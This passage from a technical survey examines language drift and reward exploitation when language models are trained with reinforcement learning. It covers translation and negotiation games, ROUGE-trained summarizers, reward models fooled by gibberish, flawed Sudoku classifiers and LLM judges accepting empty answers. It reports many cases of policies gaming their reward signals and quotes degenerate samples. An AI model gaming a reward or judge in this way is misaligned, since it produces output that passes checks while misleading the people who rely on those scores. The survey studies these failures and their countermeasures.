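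Mixing in caption training resembles the supervised updates in the negotiation game, and Lee, Cho and Kiela had used the same idea in a translation game in 2019. Caption training kept the speaker's sentences much closer to English. Their average log-probability under a separate language model was about −18 when captions had a low weight and −11 when they had an equal weight, compared with −442 for the unanchored speaker. Yet the gap between the trained listener and people stayed above 20 points. The human text preserved most of the grammar, but the speaker and listener could still develop their own uses for the sentences.

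The rerankers keep the captioning model frozen. It draws 20 candidate captions for the target scene, and a small additional network, the only part trained with REINFORCE, picks one to send. The simplest version scores how well each candidate distinguishes the two scenes. A second version multiplies this score by the caption's probability under the frozen model, which favors ordinary captions. The most successful version instead estimates which scene a listener would choose after reading each candidate, and combines that estimate with the caption's probability. People identified the target scene from its captions 86% of the time, compared with 87% when a simple rule picked a distinctive caption from those that people had written.

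This design limits drift. The reranker can pick a caption only if it is among the 20 candidates, so the caption's probability can be at most 20 times its probability in a single draw from the frozen model, a log ratio of about 3 nats for the whole message, however long training continues. The reranker can still pick a bad caption that the frozen model happens to produce, such as "the tent is in the tree", which came from the version that ignored caption probability.

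The same limit restricts what the speaker can learn, because if none of the 20 candidates is useful, training cannot make the frozen model write a better one. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that the method would work poorly with a more general model such as GPT-2, whose samples might not fit the task at all.

They also retrained several speakers against a frozen listener that had been trained on distinctive human captions. People's success rate rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with a KL penalty and from 81% to 86% for the simplest reranker, but fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker with a low weight on caption training. Freezing the listener helped in most cases, but a speaker could still learn messages that worked better for the frozen network than for people.

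### Large language models in the same negotiation

These agents were small networks that knew little or no English beyond their task. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) returned to the game of dividing books, hats and balls with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model trained on a far wider range of text. The main experiments used no human dialogues from the game, and the procedure had no KL penalty.

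Two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers kept each player's record of a game if that player scored above average, fine-tuned the model on those records, and repeated the cycle up to ten times. This method, filtered behavior cloning, uses the reward to choose which samples the model imitates. Unlike REINFORCE, it does not directly lower the probability of bad conversations.

The model's average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. In a cooperative version, where both players received the sum of their points, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in self-play and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. The language did not turn into gibberish. Conversations got shorter and vocabulary shrank under the original rules, but in the cooperative version conversations got longer and vocabulary stayed about the same or grew. The rate of false or inconsistent messages, as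 judged by GPT-4, fell from 27% to 6% under the original rules.

Most of the improvement came from following the rules and completing deals. Under the original rules, the share of self-play games ending in agreement rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. In games with people that ended in a deal, later versions of the model scored no better than earlier ones.

Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, or that stronger language models may resist drift better. A rough calculation supports the first explanation. If fine-tuning exactly reproduced the mix of conversations that the filter kept, a round that kept half of them could at most double the probability of any one conversation. If the first round kept about 7%, in line with the initial agreement rate, and the other nine kept half, that probability could rise by a factor of up to about 7,500,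 or 9 nats. By comparison, the policy in the worked example of the favored token moved 165 nats over only 24 tokens. The selection pressure was therefore modest, although 9 nats is not a strict limit because real fine-tuning can overshoot or generalize in unexpected ways.

Some of the results do show the model adapting to its own copies. When one player's gain was exactly the other's loss, the model became better at reaching agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it routinely failed to reach deals with people. In a run that began with fine-tuning on negotiations written by GPT-4, the model's score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6 between the second and third rounds of self-play, while its score against itself fell only from 5.8 to 5.6. A single drop could be noise, but a developer who tracked only self-play scores would have missed it.

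## The translation game: drift measured word by word

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game in which every message has a human-written English version to compare it with. A negotiating agent's messages have no such reference, so researchers judge its English by its fluency or by how people respond to it.

### Two translators and one reward

Agent A reads a French sentence and translates it into English. Agent B sees only A's English and translates that into German. The sentences come from Multi30k, a set of 30,000 pictures, each with a caption in French, English and German. Both agents start as ordinary translators trained on transcripts of TED talks, so A's messages are in English at first.

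A's reward is

R = log p_B(correct German | A's English),

which is the log of the probability that B assigns to the human German caption after reading A's message. A learns from this reward through REINFORCE. B learns at the same time by supervised training on the German captions, so it gets better at producing the right German from whatever A writes. Neither agent trains on the English captions, which serve only for scoring.

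The BLEU score of B's German against the human German measures how well the pair does its task, and the BLEU score of A's English against the human English measures how far the messages have drifted. If A invented a code that only B understood, the German score would stay high while the English score collapsed. The English score also drops when A makes ordinary translation mistakes, so its change during training is more informative about drift than its level.

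Before RL, the English score was 27.18 and the German score 16.30. Training both agents without an anchor raised the German score to 24.51 and cut the English score to 12.38. In a control run, Lee and colleagues froze A and trained only B, which raised the German score to 22.37, so about three quarters of the improvement required no change in A's English. B mostly needed practice with captions, which differ considerably from TED talks. Training A as well raised the German score by only another 2.1 points and lowered the English score by 14.8. Even that German gain is uncertain, because the unanchored pair's German score had a standard deviation of 1.5 over three runs.

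### What the drifted English looked like

One human caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The unanchored A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". B translated this into a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. Since A's English has no word for "man", "teaching" had probably come to mean "man".

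For a child sitting on a rock, A wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and B's German matched the human caption word for word. When another message began with "a punk sits" and ended with "next next a airline", B wrote that a child was sitting at a table reading a book, but the child was eating a snack. B seems to have filled in a detail that is common in captions, so a good German sentence does not prove that all of its meaning came from A's message.

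**Repetition.** In a typical unanchored message, about 35% of the tokens repeated an earlier one, compared with 13% before RL and 9% in human captions. The reward doesn't penalize repeated words or directly favor ending the message. Repeating "table" may also make B less likely to miss it. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) found a similar effect in networks that started without any language. One network sent another a string of up to 30 symbols to identify one of 1,000 inputs. With no penalty for length, messages grew toward the maximum, and the most common inputs got the longest ones. These long messages were easier to tell apart, even for untrained listeners. When the researchers added a penalty for length, common inputs got shorter messages, just as common words are shorter in human languages.

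A's messages grew so long that Lee and colleagues capped them at the length of the French sentence. BLEU falls when an output contains many extra words, so without a cap the English score would partly have measured length. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later ran the game with and without the cap. The English score fell by 10.2 points without the cap and still fell by 6.0 with it. The drift also appeared when they replaced REINFORCE with a method that passes B's error signal back through A's choice of words, so it does not depend on REINFORCE.

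**Missing function words.** For each type of word, Lee and colleagues measured how often A produced the words that appeared in the human English. The table compares the unanchored agent with one also rewarded for fluent English.

| Type of word | No anchor | With fluency reward |
|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% |
| Full stop | 36% | 84% |
| Articles and other determiners | 57% | 72% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% |
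| Verbs | 17% | 18% |

The fluency reward brought back many function words but hardly any nouns or verbs, which suggests that drift had mainly removed grammar. The comparison is indirect because Lee and colleagues give no such figures for A before RL. Their explanation is that A mainly has to get the content across to B. B has already learned German grammar and can usually place articles and full stops correctly in a German sentence without help from the English.

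Models can also drop function words when space is short. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that recent frontier models tend to skip optional words, such as "that" in "the house that the contractors built". When they fine-tuned a model with a length penalty, its usage also became less like people's. But a shortage of space doesn't explain A's messages very well, since A had room to write "table" six times.

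In ordinary English, a few words such as "the" and "of" account for a large share of the text. The unanchored A used these words less and rarer words more, which flattened its word-frequency curve. Across the development set of held-out captions, its vocabulary grew from 2,867 to 3,197 different tokens, although each message contained fewer different tokens (9.2, down from 12.0). Lee and colleagues suggest that common words do little to help B tell one caption from another. Their training also included an entropy bonus for A, which would flatten the curve too. They did not test the two explanations separately.

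**Swapped meanings.** In one trained model, A used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose human version contained "child". None of the training data linked the two words, so the agents must have created the link during RL. Lee and colleagues call this token flipping. It doesn't lower the reward, because B learns to translate "punk" as "Kind", the German word for "child".

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyze the smallest game in which such a swap can happen. A speaker sees one of two shapes and sends "push red" or "push blue", and a listener pushes a button. The reward depends on the shape and the button but not on the message. Let s be the probability that the speaker uses the words in their normal sense, and l the probability that the listener reads them that way. Under gradient training,

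rate of change of s = l − ½
rate of change of l = s − ½.

If s + l starts below 1, both fall to zero and the two messages swap meanings. Suppose the listener reads the words normally 60% of the time (l = 0.6), but the speaker uses them normally only 30% of the time (s = 0.3). The listener then gets more reward by learning the speaker's reversed usage, and once l drops below one half, the reward no longer pushes the speaker back toward normal usage.

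Two pretrained translators should start well above this threshold for a word as common as "child", so the analysis better explains why a swap can last than how this one began. Chance samples or the entropy bonus might have started it. Jacob and colleagues also prove that, in their game, if a listener serves two similar speakers with different tasks and starts out reading the words normally more than half the time, it keeps doing so. A reversed meaning that suits one task then fails in the other. Another option is to freeze the listener. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes this as largely preventing semantic drift. Lee and colleagues tested a frozen A but not a frozen B.

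### A reward for fluency

To keep A's messages fluent, Lee and colleagues added a second term to its reward:

R = log p_B(correct German | A's English) + β_LM · log p_LM(A's English).

Here p_LM is the probability of the message under a separate, frozen language model trained on English text, and β_LM sets the weight of the new term. A message such as "table table table" has a low probability under this model, so the new term lowers its reward.

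The English score rose from 12.38 to between 21.63 and 25.05, depending on the text used to train the language model. Wikipedia articles gave the lowest score in that range, and image captions from the MS COCO collection gave the highest. Combining Wikipedia with two caption collections provided the most training text but gave a score of only 23.60. Text that resembled the messages was more useful here than a larger amount of text.

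The language model scores A's message without the French sentence, so its reward measures fluency but not accuracy. With this reward, A described the man at the table as "a old man in a jacket looking on the table" and then added stray quotation marks. The grammar is mostly back, but the jacket's color is missing from both A's message and B's German. A also still swapped word meanings, though less than before, since a phrase like "a punk sitting on a rock" is fluent even when it mistranslates the French.

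The quotation marks are a side effect of the new reward. They are rare in Multi30k captions but common in the texts on which language models train, and A learned to produce far too many of them. More generally, A overused common words, and its vocabulary shrank to 2,438 tokens. Maximizing probability under a language model favors the most predictable wording, which isn't how people write either. Lee and colleagues also tried giving the fluency reward at every word instead of once per message, but the results were worse. They suspect that A focused on this frequent reward and neglected the translation task.

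### A reward for matching the picture

The second constraint uses the pictures. Lee and colleagues trained a model on captioned photographs to judge which picture a sentence describes, and added its judgment to A's reward:

R = log p_B(correct German | A's English) + β_G · log p_G(picture | A's English).

The translators never see the picture. It affects only the reward, which is higher when A's message, read as normal English, identifies the right image. If A writes "punk" for "child", the message matches the picture less well, because the model that scores the match learned its vocabulary from human captions. The main experiments combined this reward with the fluency reward. The table gives average BLEU scores over three runs.

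| Text used to train the language model | English, without pictures | English, with pictures | German, without pictures | German, with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fluency reward | 12.38 | 14.20 | 24.51 | 26.23 |
| Wikipedia | 21.63 | 23.65 | 26.88 | 27.87 |
| MS COCO captions | 25.05 | 26.24 | 27.66 | 27.86 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 | 25.99 | 27.60 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 24.75 | 27.67 | 28.08 |

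Adding pictures to the fluency reward raised the English score by one to two points, a statistically significant improvement in every case. The best English score, 26.24, is within a point of the score before RL. The best German score, 28.08, came from a different run, whose language model was trained on all three collections. With language models trained on captions, adding pictures raised the German score by only about 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

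Without the picture reward, the messages were slightly more fluent according to the separate language model but less accurate according to BLEU, so the agent trained on fluency alone had lost some meaning in exchange for smoother wording. With both rewards, A described the old man correctly, including his black jacket, and Lee and colleagues saw no swapped words.

Pictures alone did little to improve the English, because a model that matches sentences to images can still match a badly formed sentence to the right image. Later work on image captions had the same problem with CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a text fits an image. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) reports that captioning models trained on this score alone often repeated words. The remedy was to train a classifier to distinguish human captions from copies with repeated, removed or shuffled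 words, and to add its grammar score to the reward. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) also reports repetition and lost grammar with CLIP rewards.

### Whether better German required worse English

Every constrained pair in the table translated into German better than the unconstrained pair. The best constrained pair beat the unconstrained pair by 3.6 points and the pair with a frozen A by 5.7. A therefore had something useful to learn and could learn it without abandoning English. Lee and colleagues argue that the constraints leave fewer possible codes to search through and make the messages more stable. B also began with a working knowledge of English, which becomes less useful as A's messages drift.

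The agents had learned English from talks, so part of the advantage may simply come from A learning the usual wording of captions from a language model trained on them. This cannot explain all of the gain, because the language model trained only on Wikipedia also improved the German by 2.4 points.

Later versions of the game give weaker support for the idea that anchoring improves the task score. In Lu and colleagues' version, freezing A raised the German score by only 5.3 points, while unanchored training raised it by 11.3. But their countermeasure, seeded iterated learning, raised it by 12.6 and preserved the English. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the game with six-layer Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Unanchored RL lowered the English score from 36.3 to 29.6, a much smaller fall than in the original, and its German score of 33.2 tied for the highest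 with that of a penalty modeled on the fluency reward. The penalty raised the English score only to 30.8, while their method, Elastic Reset, kept it at 36.3 and scored 0.3 points lower in German. With these stronger networks, preventing drift slightly lowered the task score rather than improving it.

The amount of drift in the original experiment also depends on the setup. Both translators were single-layer recurrent networks with 256 hidden units, which is small by current standards. Lee and colleagues stopped each run according to its German score on held-out captions, so the English scores measure A's drift only up to that point, and longer training could have increased it. The constraints relied on English text and captioned photographs, and similar data may not exist for other tasks.

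In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that any fixed limit on a model's divergence from human language also limits the highest reward it can reach when the reward depends only on a correct final answer. This is because the best possible policy puts all its probability on a single answer, while human language always leaves some probability for others. The theorem is compatible with the results above because it concerns the maximum over all possible models, whereas Lee and colleagues measured what particular agents learned in a limited run. Even their best pair of agents remained 2.7 points below a network of the same size trained to translate directly from French to German, so the German could still improve without giving up the English. Sullivan and Koller also note that their proof does not establish how much drift a practically good reward requires.

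## Gibberish that scores well: automatic metrics and learned reward models

In the negotiation and translation games, language drifted partly because two networks were learning together. A fixed scorer removes that cause, because it can't learn a private code. But policies trained against fixed scorers have produced degenerate text too, because every scorer overrates some texts and RL tends to find them.

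### Training on ROUGE

Early work on RL for text generation used automatic metrics as rewards. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The reward was ROUGE-L, a metric based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, with gaps allowed, in both the generated summary and the human-written one.

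Training began from a supervised summarizer. For each article, the policy generated one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most likely token. The update used the difference between the two summaries' scores.

Five Mechanical Turk workers then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance. In the table, ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words.

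| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| RL mixed with supervised training | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training with RL alone produced the highest ROUGE scores and the lowest human ratings. The most common fault was short, broken-off sentences toward the end of a summary. One summary of a Formula 1 report opened with two good sentences and ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary of the same article scored 42. Fragments can match words in the human summary, and ROUGE does not measure whether they form sentences.

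The kind of damage depended on the metric. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, the summaries almost always grew to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. The program that generated the test summaries blocked any three-word sequence from repeating. Without that rule, the policy trained on ROUGE-L might have produced repeated phrases as well as fragments.

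The remedy was to train on both objectives at once:

L = γ · L_RL + (1 − γ) · L_ML, with γ = 0.9984.

L_RL is the loss for the reward, and L_ML is the ordinary supervised loss, which falls as the human summary becomes more likely. The two losses have very different sizes, so L_ML matters more than its tiny weight suggests. L_RL multiplies a summary's log-probability by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is often close to zero, while L_ML uses the whole log-probability of the human summary.

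The mixed model kept a little over half of RL's gain in ROUGE-1, and people found it slightly more readable than the supervised model. On New York Times articles, it scored only 0.2 points lower in ROUGE-1 than RL alone (47.03 compared with 47.22). *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used the same mixture in all its RL experiments to keep its summaries readable.

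### A sentiment classifier without a KL penalty

ROUGE compares each output with text a person wrote about the same article, so the reward is at least loosely tied to human text. A learned reward model can score an output without such a reference. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small network on Amazon reviews to estimate whether a text was positive, then used its estimate, expressed as log-odds, as the reward when GPT-2 continued excerpts from books. Their main runs included a KL penalty, but they also published samples from a run without one.

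The samples start from three different excerpts, including a quarrel about a dress and a question about an aircraft that exploded. The policy continued each one with the same text: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average score was about +8.0, which means the classifier assigned the text a 99.97% probability of being positive. Words such as "easily" and "instantly" may have been common in favorable product reviews, but the researchers did not investigate why the string scored so well.

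They also tried replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The target entropy was 30 nats, equivalent to choosing evenly among about ten trillion texts. The continuations now differed from one another, but they were still gibberish. They contained various adverbs, names such as Liam and Chloe, and the phrase "Love this ride instantly". The average score was again about +8.0.

The bonus failed because it rewards variety regardless of what the texts contain. If one meaningless string of adverbs scores well, many rearrangements of it probably do too, and a policy can get the bonus by switching among them. A KL penalty also encourages variety, but it lowers the reward for text to which the starting model assigns low probability, and only this second effect favors English over gibberish.

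This classifier was easy to exploit. It had only six layers, and it was trained on product reviews, so even ordinary passages from novels were unlike its training data. Reward models trained on human judgments of the task itself should be harder to exploit.

### Human preference rises, then falls

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested such reward models at OpenAI. The models learned from comparisons of summaries of posts on the discussion site Reddit, and gave each summary a score r so that

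probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

A one-point lead in score therefore corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring summary. The summarizer started as a supervised model and was then trained with RL to raise this score, with a KL penalty.

A policy with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with a suitable penalty, wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

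To test how far they could optimize against an early version of their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues used it to train a series of policies with KL penalties of different strengths. People then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved away from the supervised model, human preference for their summaries first rose and then fell, while the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising. Eventually, predicted and actual preferences became anti-correlated.

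The published samples come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model. One post complained that a landlord had not fixed a broken fridge for a month. The policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of other posts follow much the same template. Somebody stubbornly does something, this is "negatively effecting" two areas of life, and the writer ends with an insult and a plea such as "pls halp".

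The researchers note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, whereas the sentiment policy ignored its prompts. One likely reason is that text can be positive whatever the prompt, while this kind of reward model's score depends on whether a summary fits its post. In a separate test, reward models scored a post's own title above a random title at least 97% of the time. The summarization policy therefore had to keep some of the post's content, but its wording could still become very strange.

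Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with learned reward models using best-of-n sampling, without any RL. They drew up to 2,048 summaries from a supervised model and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model. As the number of samples grew, human preference for the chosen summaries peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. ROUGE also became less informative as summaries improved. It matched human preferences on about 57% of pairs from the supervised model, but on pairs from the policy trained on human feedback it matched only about 50%, which is chance level. The reward models matched human preferences on 62% of the pairs from that policy.

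Like the rerankers in the guessing game, best-of-n selection could not create a new kind of text. Its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6.6 nats for n = 2,048. Selecting with a weak metric can therefore reduce quality by picking the wrong summaries from a fairly ordinary set.

Distance from the supervised model does not alone determine quality, however. When best-of-n and RL reached the same average reward, RL had moved further from that model, but people judged the two methods' summaries about equally good. Some of the movement apparently made little difference to readers.

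### Why a reward model overrates strange text

A reward model learns from comparisons that nearly all involve fairly ordinary text. Training determines the difference in score between the summaries in each pair. If no pair compares a normal summary with one that ends in "pls halp", nothing in training lowers the second one's score. The model still scores it, using whatever features helped it judge ordinary summaries.

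Some of these features are misleading even in mild cases. Stiennon and colleagues took human summaries from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the version with the added question higher 66% of the time. The pleas for help in the degenerate summaries look like an extreme result of this bias. The policy that wrote them was trained against an earlier reward model of the same size.

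A larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, made this mistake only about 26% of the time. But it gave a higher score to a post's title written twice than to the title written once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

The problem grows with the number of texts the policy can produce. Suppose, as a simplification, that a score is the text's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. The largest error among 2,048 texts would typically be about 3.5 standard deviations. GPT-2 can produce roughly 10^113 texts of 24 tokens, and the largest error among them would typically be about 23 standard deviations. Almost all of these texts are meaningless, so the highest-scoring one would very likely be meaningless too, unless differences in true quality were enormous.

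Real errors are not independent, because a network gives similar scores to similar texts. This should make the largest errors smaller than in the calculation, but it also makes them easier to reach in small steps, as in the worked example of the favored token. Lambert describes policies that repeat rare tokens because quirks in the reward model's training cause those tokens to raise the score.

The problem also grows during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model trained only on the starting model's replies becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from them. Statisticians call this mismatch between training data and later data distribution shift.

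Ziegler and colleagues tried to keep up with the shift by collecting new human comparisons throughout RL and retraining the reward model 19 times. This made little difference in continuing a story in a given style. In summarization, people preferred the resulting policy roughly two-thirds of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's text. But collecting labels during training made the software much more complicated and careless labelers harder to catch.

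### High test accuracy does not prevent it

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out examples, which resemble its training data. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* that this accuracy can be a poor guide to how the reward model behaves during RL.

The experiment used Sudoku puzzles written as strings of digits, because a program can check with certainty whether a finished puzzle is valid. A policy received the first part of a puzzle and had to write the rest. Its reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the solution was valid. The classifier had been trained on examples with a deliberate flaw.

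| Flaw in the classifier's training examples | Accuracy on held-out examples | Valid solutions during RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% were invalid puzzles labeled as valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | Under 15% |
| Almost all invalid puzzles repeated a digit among the last nine | 99.9% | About 7% in the first 1,500 steps |
| Every puzzle ended in 1 | 96.5% | Under 10% |

The average reward exceeded 0.8 in all three experiments, so the classifier was treating most of the invalid solutions as correct.

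In the experiment with wrong labels, only 500 of a million examples were mislabeled. No correctly labeled example ended in 7, so the classifier learned to treat a final 7 as a sign of a valid puzzle. After RL, about 85% of the policy's solutions ended in 7. A model that only imitated the examples labeled valid, including the mislabeled ones, solved 74.7% of puzzles.

When the flaw was repetition, the classifier learned the shortcut of checking the last nine digits, which was enough to classify nearly every training example. Training therefore did little to teach it the other rules of Sudoku. The policy learned to avoid repeating digits in those nine positions and broke the other rules instead.

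In the third experiment, every label was correct, but the examples covered too few cases. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid puzzles that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. A test set containing only puzzles that ended in 1 could not reveal the higher error rate.

Pang and colleagues found the same problems in ordinary text. In one experiment, a network learned from expert annotations to predict which words of an English translation were free of errors, and its predictions served as the reward for a Chinese–English translator. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as correct, and after RL more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. In another run, the policy overused "conduct", a rare word that the experts had almost always marked as correct. For example, it wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" about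 a virus. The translator's BLEU score never exceeded 21.0 in these runs, compared with 23.1 for supervised training alone.

Gaps in the training examples caused two other failures. In one, a summarizer was rewarded when a classifier rated its summary as faithful to a group of articles, but the classifier's training examples included no summaries shorter than seven tokens. More than 90% of the summarizer's outputs ended up with at most two tokens, so they could hardly contradict the articles but were useless as summaries.

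The other case involved BLEURT, a learned metric for translation. Its training data contained almost no highly repetitive translations (58 of 247,157). For long sentences, BLEURT gave an average score of 42.7 to translations in which more than 40% of three-token sequences were repeats, and 42.3 to those with less than 20%. Repetition increased as RL raised the BLEURT score. Because the two averages were almost equal, it seems more likely that the reward failed to penalize this drift than that it encouraged it.

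These experiments used small, specialized networks and were meant to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. They also included a KL penalty, but in the BLEURT experiment even a strong penalty did not eliminate the repetition.

### The same failure in current language models

Recent language models write much better English before RL begins than earlier ones did, and their scorers are much larger. RL can still exploit the scorers' errors, but the resulting text is often fluent.

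In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to translate subtitles from everyday speech. Their reward model had learned to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those Qwen produced before RL, with 99.5% accuracy. During RL, the reward model's score for the policy kept rising, but scores from GPT-4o, used as an independent judge, rose at first and then fell. The policy had begun to add content that was not in the source subtitles.

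The reward model had learned to recognize the weaknesses of Qwen's early translations, but the policy's later translations had different weaknesses. Li and colleagues therefore alternated between training the policy and retraining the reward model on the policy's latest output. This alternation was unstable without a second signal, so they also had the reward model predict BLEU scores.

Policies can also exploit translation metrics. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) examines MetricX, which can rate a translation from −25 (worst) to 0 (best) without a human reference. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. MetricX gave −3.08 to an English paraphrase, −2.36 to a Korean translation, and −2.05 to a Chinese translation with an invented extra clause.

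RL on such metrics amplified the errors in some languages, until a model just repeated the source sentence. Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that any output in the wrong language, as detected by a language-identification program, received the minimum score of −25. For outputs in the right language, a second score compared the words of the source and the translation, so missing or invented content lowered the reward. They also used a light KL penalty in training.

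*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for COMET, another learned metric. When COMET was the only reward, its score rose while BLEU fell rapidly, because the policy wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. Combining the two metrics remedied this. BLEU is crude, but its weaknesses differ from COMET's, so a text that exploits one metric is less likely to score well on both.

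A policy can also exploit a general-purpose language model acting as the judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a run in which a 72-billion-parameter model compared a policy's responses with reference answers and rewarded those it considered correct. The policy collapsed into writing only brief introductory phrases, with no solution, and the judge kept accepting them. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the starting model surged. The phrases were normal English, but the starting model would very rarely have ended a response there.

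In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that leading reward models can rate meaningless text above GPT-5's answers, even though they give random strings of tokens low scores.

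## The KL penalty: how it works and where it fails

A KL penalty lowers the policy's reward for text that the starting model would rarely write, so gibberish has to score far above ordinary text before training favors it. The penalty does not correct the scorer's errors, so it protects grammar well but gives much less protection against bad content that the starting model might plausibly have written.

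### From melodies to chatbots

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, borrowed the idea from control theory, where it is known as KL-control, and first tried it on music. They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then used RL to teach it rules of composition, such as staying in key. A frozen copy of the network served as the anchor, and training maximized

average of r/c − D(π ‖ ρ),

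where the constant c does the same job as the weight β in later work. The original network had a habit of repeating notes. After anchored training, the share of notes in overlong repeats fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A comparison network trained on the rules alone forgot the songs. The frozen copy gave its notes a typical probability of 0.026, or one in 38, and there were 38 actions to choose from, so by that measure its choices were as good as random.

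Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the method to chatbots. They trained on a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges with people. They rewarded the bot mostly for signs that the person was enjoying the chat, such as cheerful replies, and partly for asking questions. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question every turn, used the maximum of 30 tokens, and wrote phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

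People rated the unanchored bot's fluency 2.4 out of 7 and the anchored bots' fluency 3.2 to 3.7. The anchor may have helped partly because the bots learned from fixed data. A policy that cannot try out its replies tends to overestimate unfamiliar ones, and the anchor steers it away from them. The anchored bots also drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model, but people rated their conversations no higher than the pretrained model's.

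### One token's penalty

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2 in what became its usual form:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used the KL penalty to preserve variety and to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model was reliable. In the story tasks, labelers judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

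The log ratio of a text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so each token adds its own term to the penalty. In the earlier example, a flawed reward gives 1 point for every occurrence of a favored token that the starting model writes with probability 0.001. We set β to 0.2 here.

Early in training, the policy writes the token with probability 0.02, which is 20 times its starting value. The log of 20 is 3.0, so the penalty is 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6. The token's net reward is still positive, at 0.4 points, so training keeps making it more likely.

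If the favored token's probability reached 0.5, the ratio would be 500 and the penalty 1.24, for a net reward of -0.24. Every ordinary token would be half as likely as it was at the start, so its log ratio would be negative and it would receive a bonus of 0.14. The next update would therefore make the favored token less likely. Its probability stops changing at about 0.13, where favored and ordinary tokens both receive a net reward of about 0.03.

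Choosing β is awkward, because runs that differ only in their random seed can end up at quite different distances from the starting model. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues let a controller set it. After each batch, the controller computes

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the policy is more than 20% beyond the target, β rises by 2% per batch, which doubles it in about 35 batches. If the policy is too close to the starting model, β falls. The target was 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 for vividly descriptive ones. The summarizers used a fixed β instead, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

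The controller fixes how far the policy moves from the reference model, but not how its text changes. In the token example, a target of 10 nats would lead to a β of about 0.21, and the favored token would fill one in every nine positions, or two to three in each 24-token text.

### Where anchored training settles

A short calculation gives the best policy under the penalty. Move the reward inside the logarithm, and the quantity that training maximizes becomes

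average of [r − β log(π/ρ)] = −β · average of log [π / (ρ · exp(r/β))].

Now define a target distribution

π* = ρ · exp(r/β) / Z,

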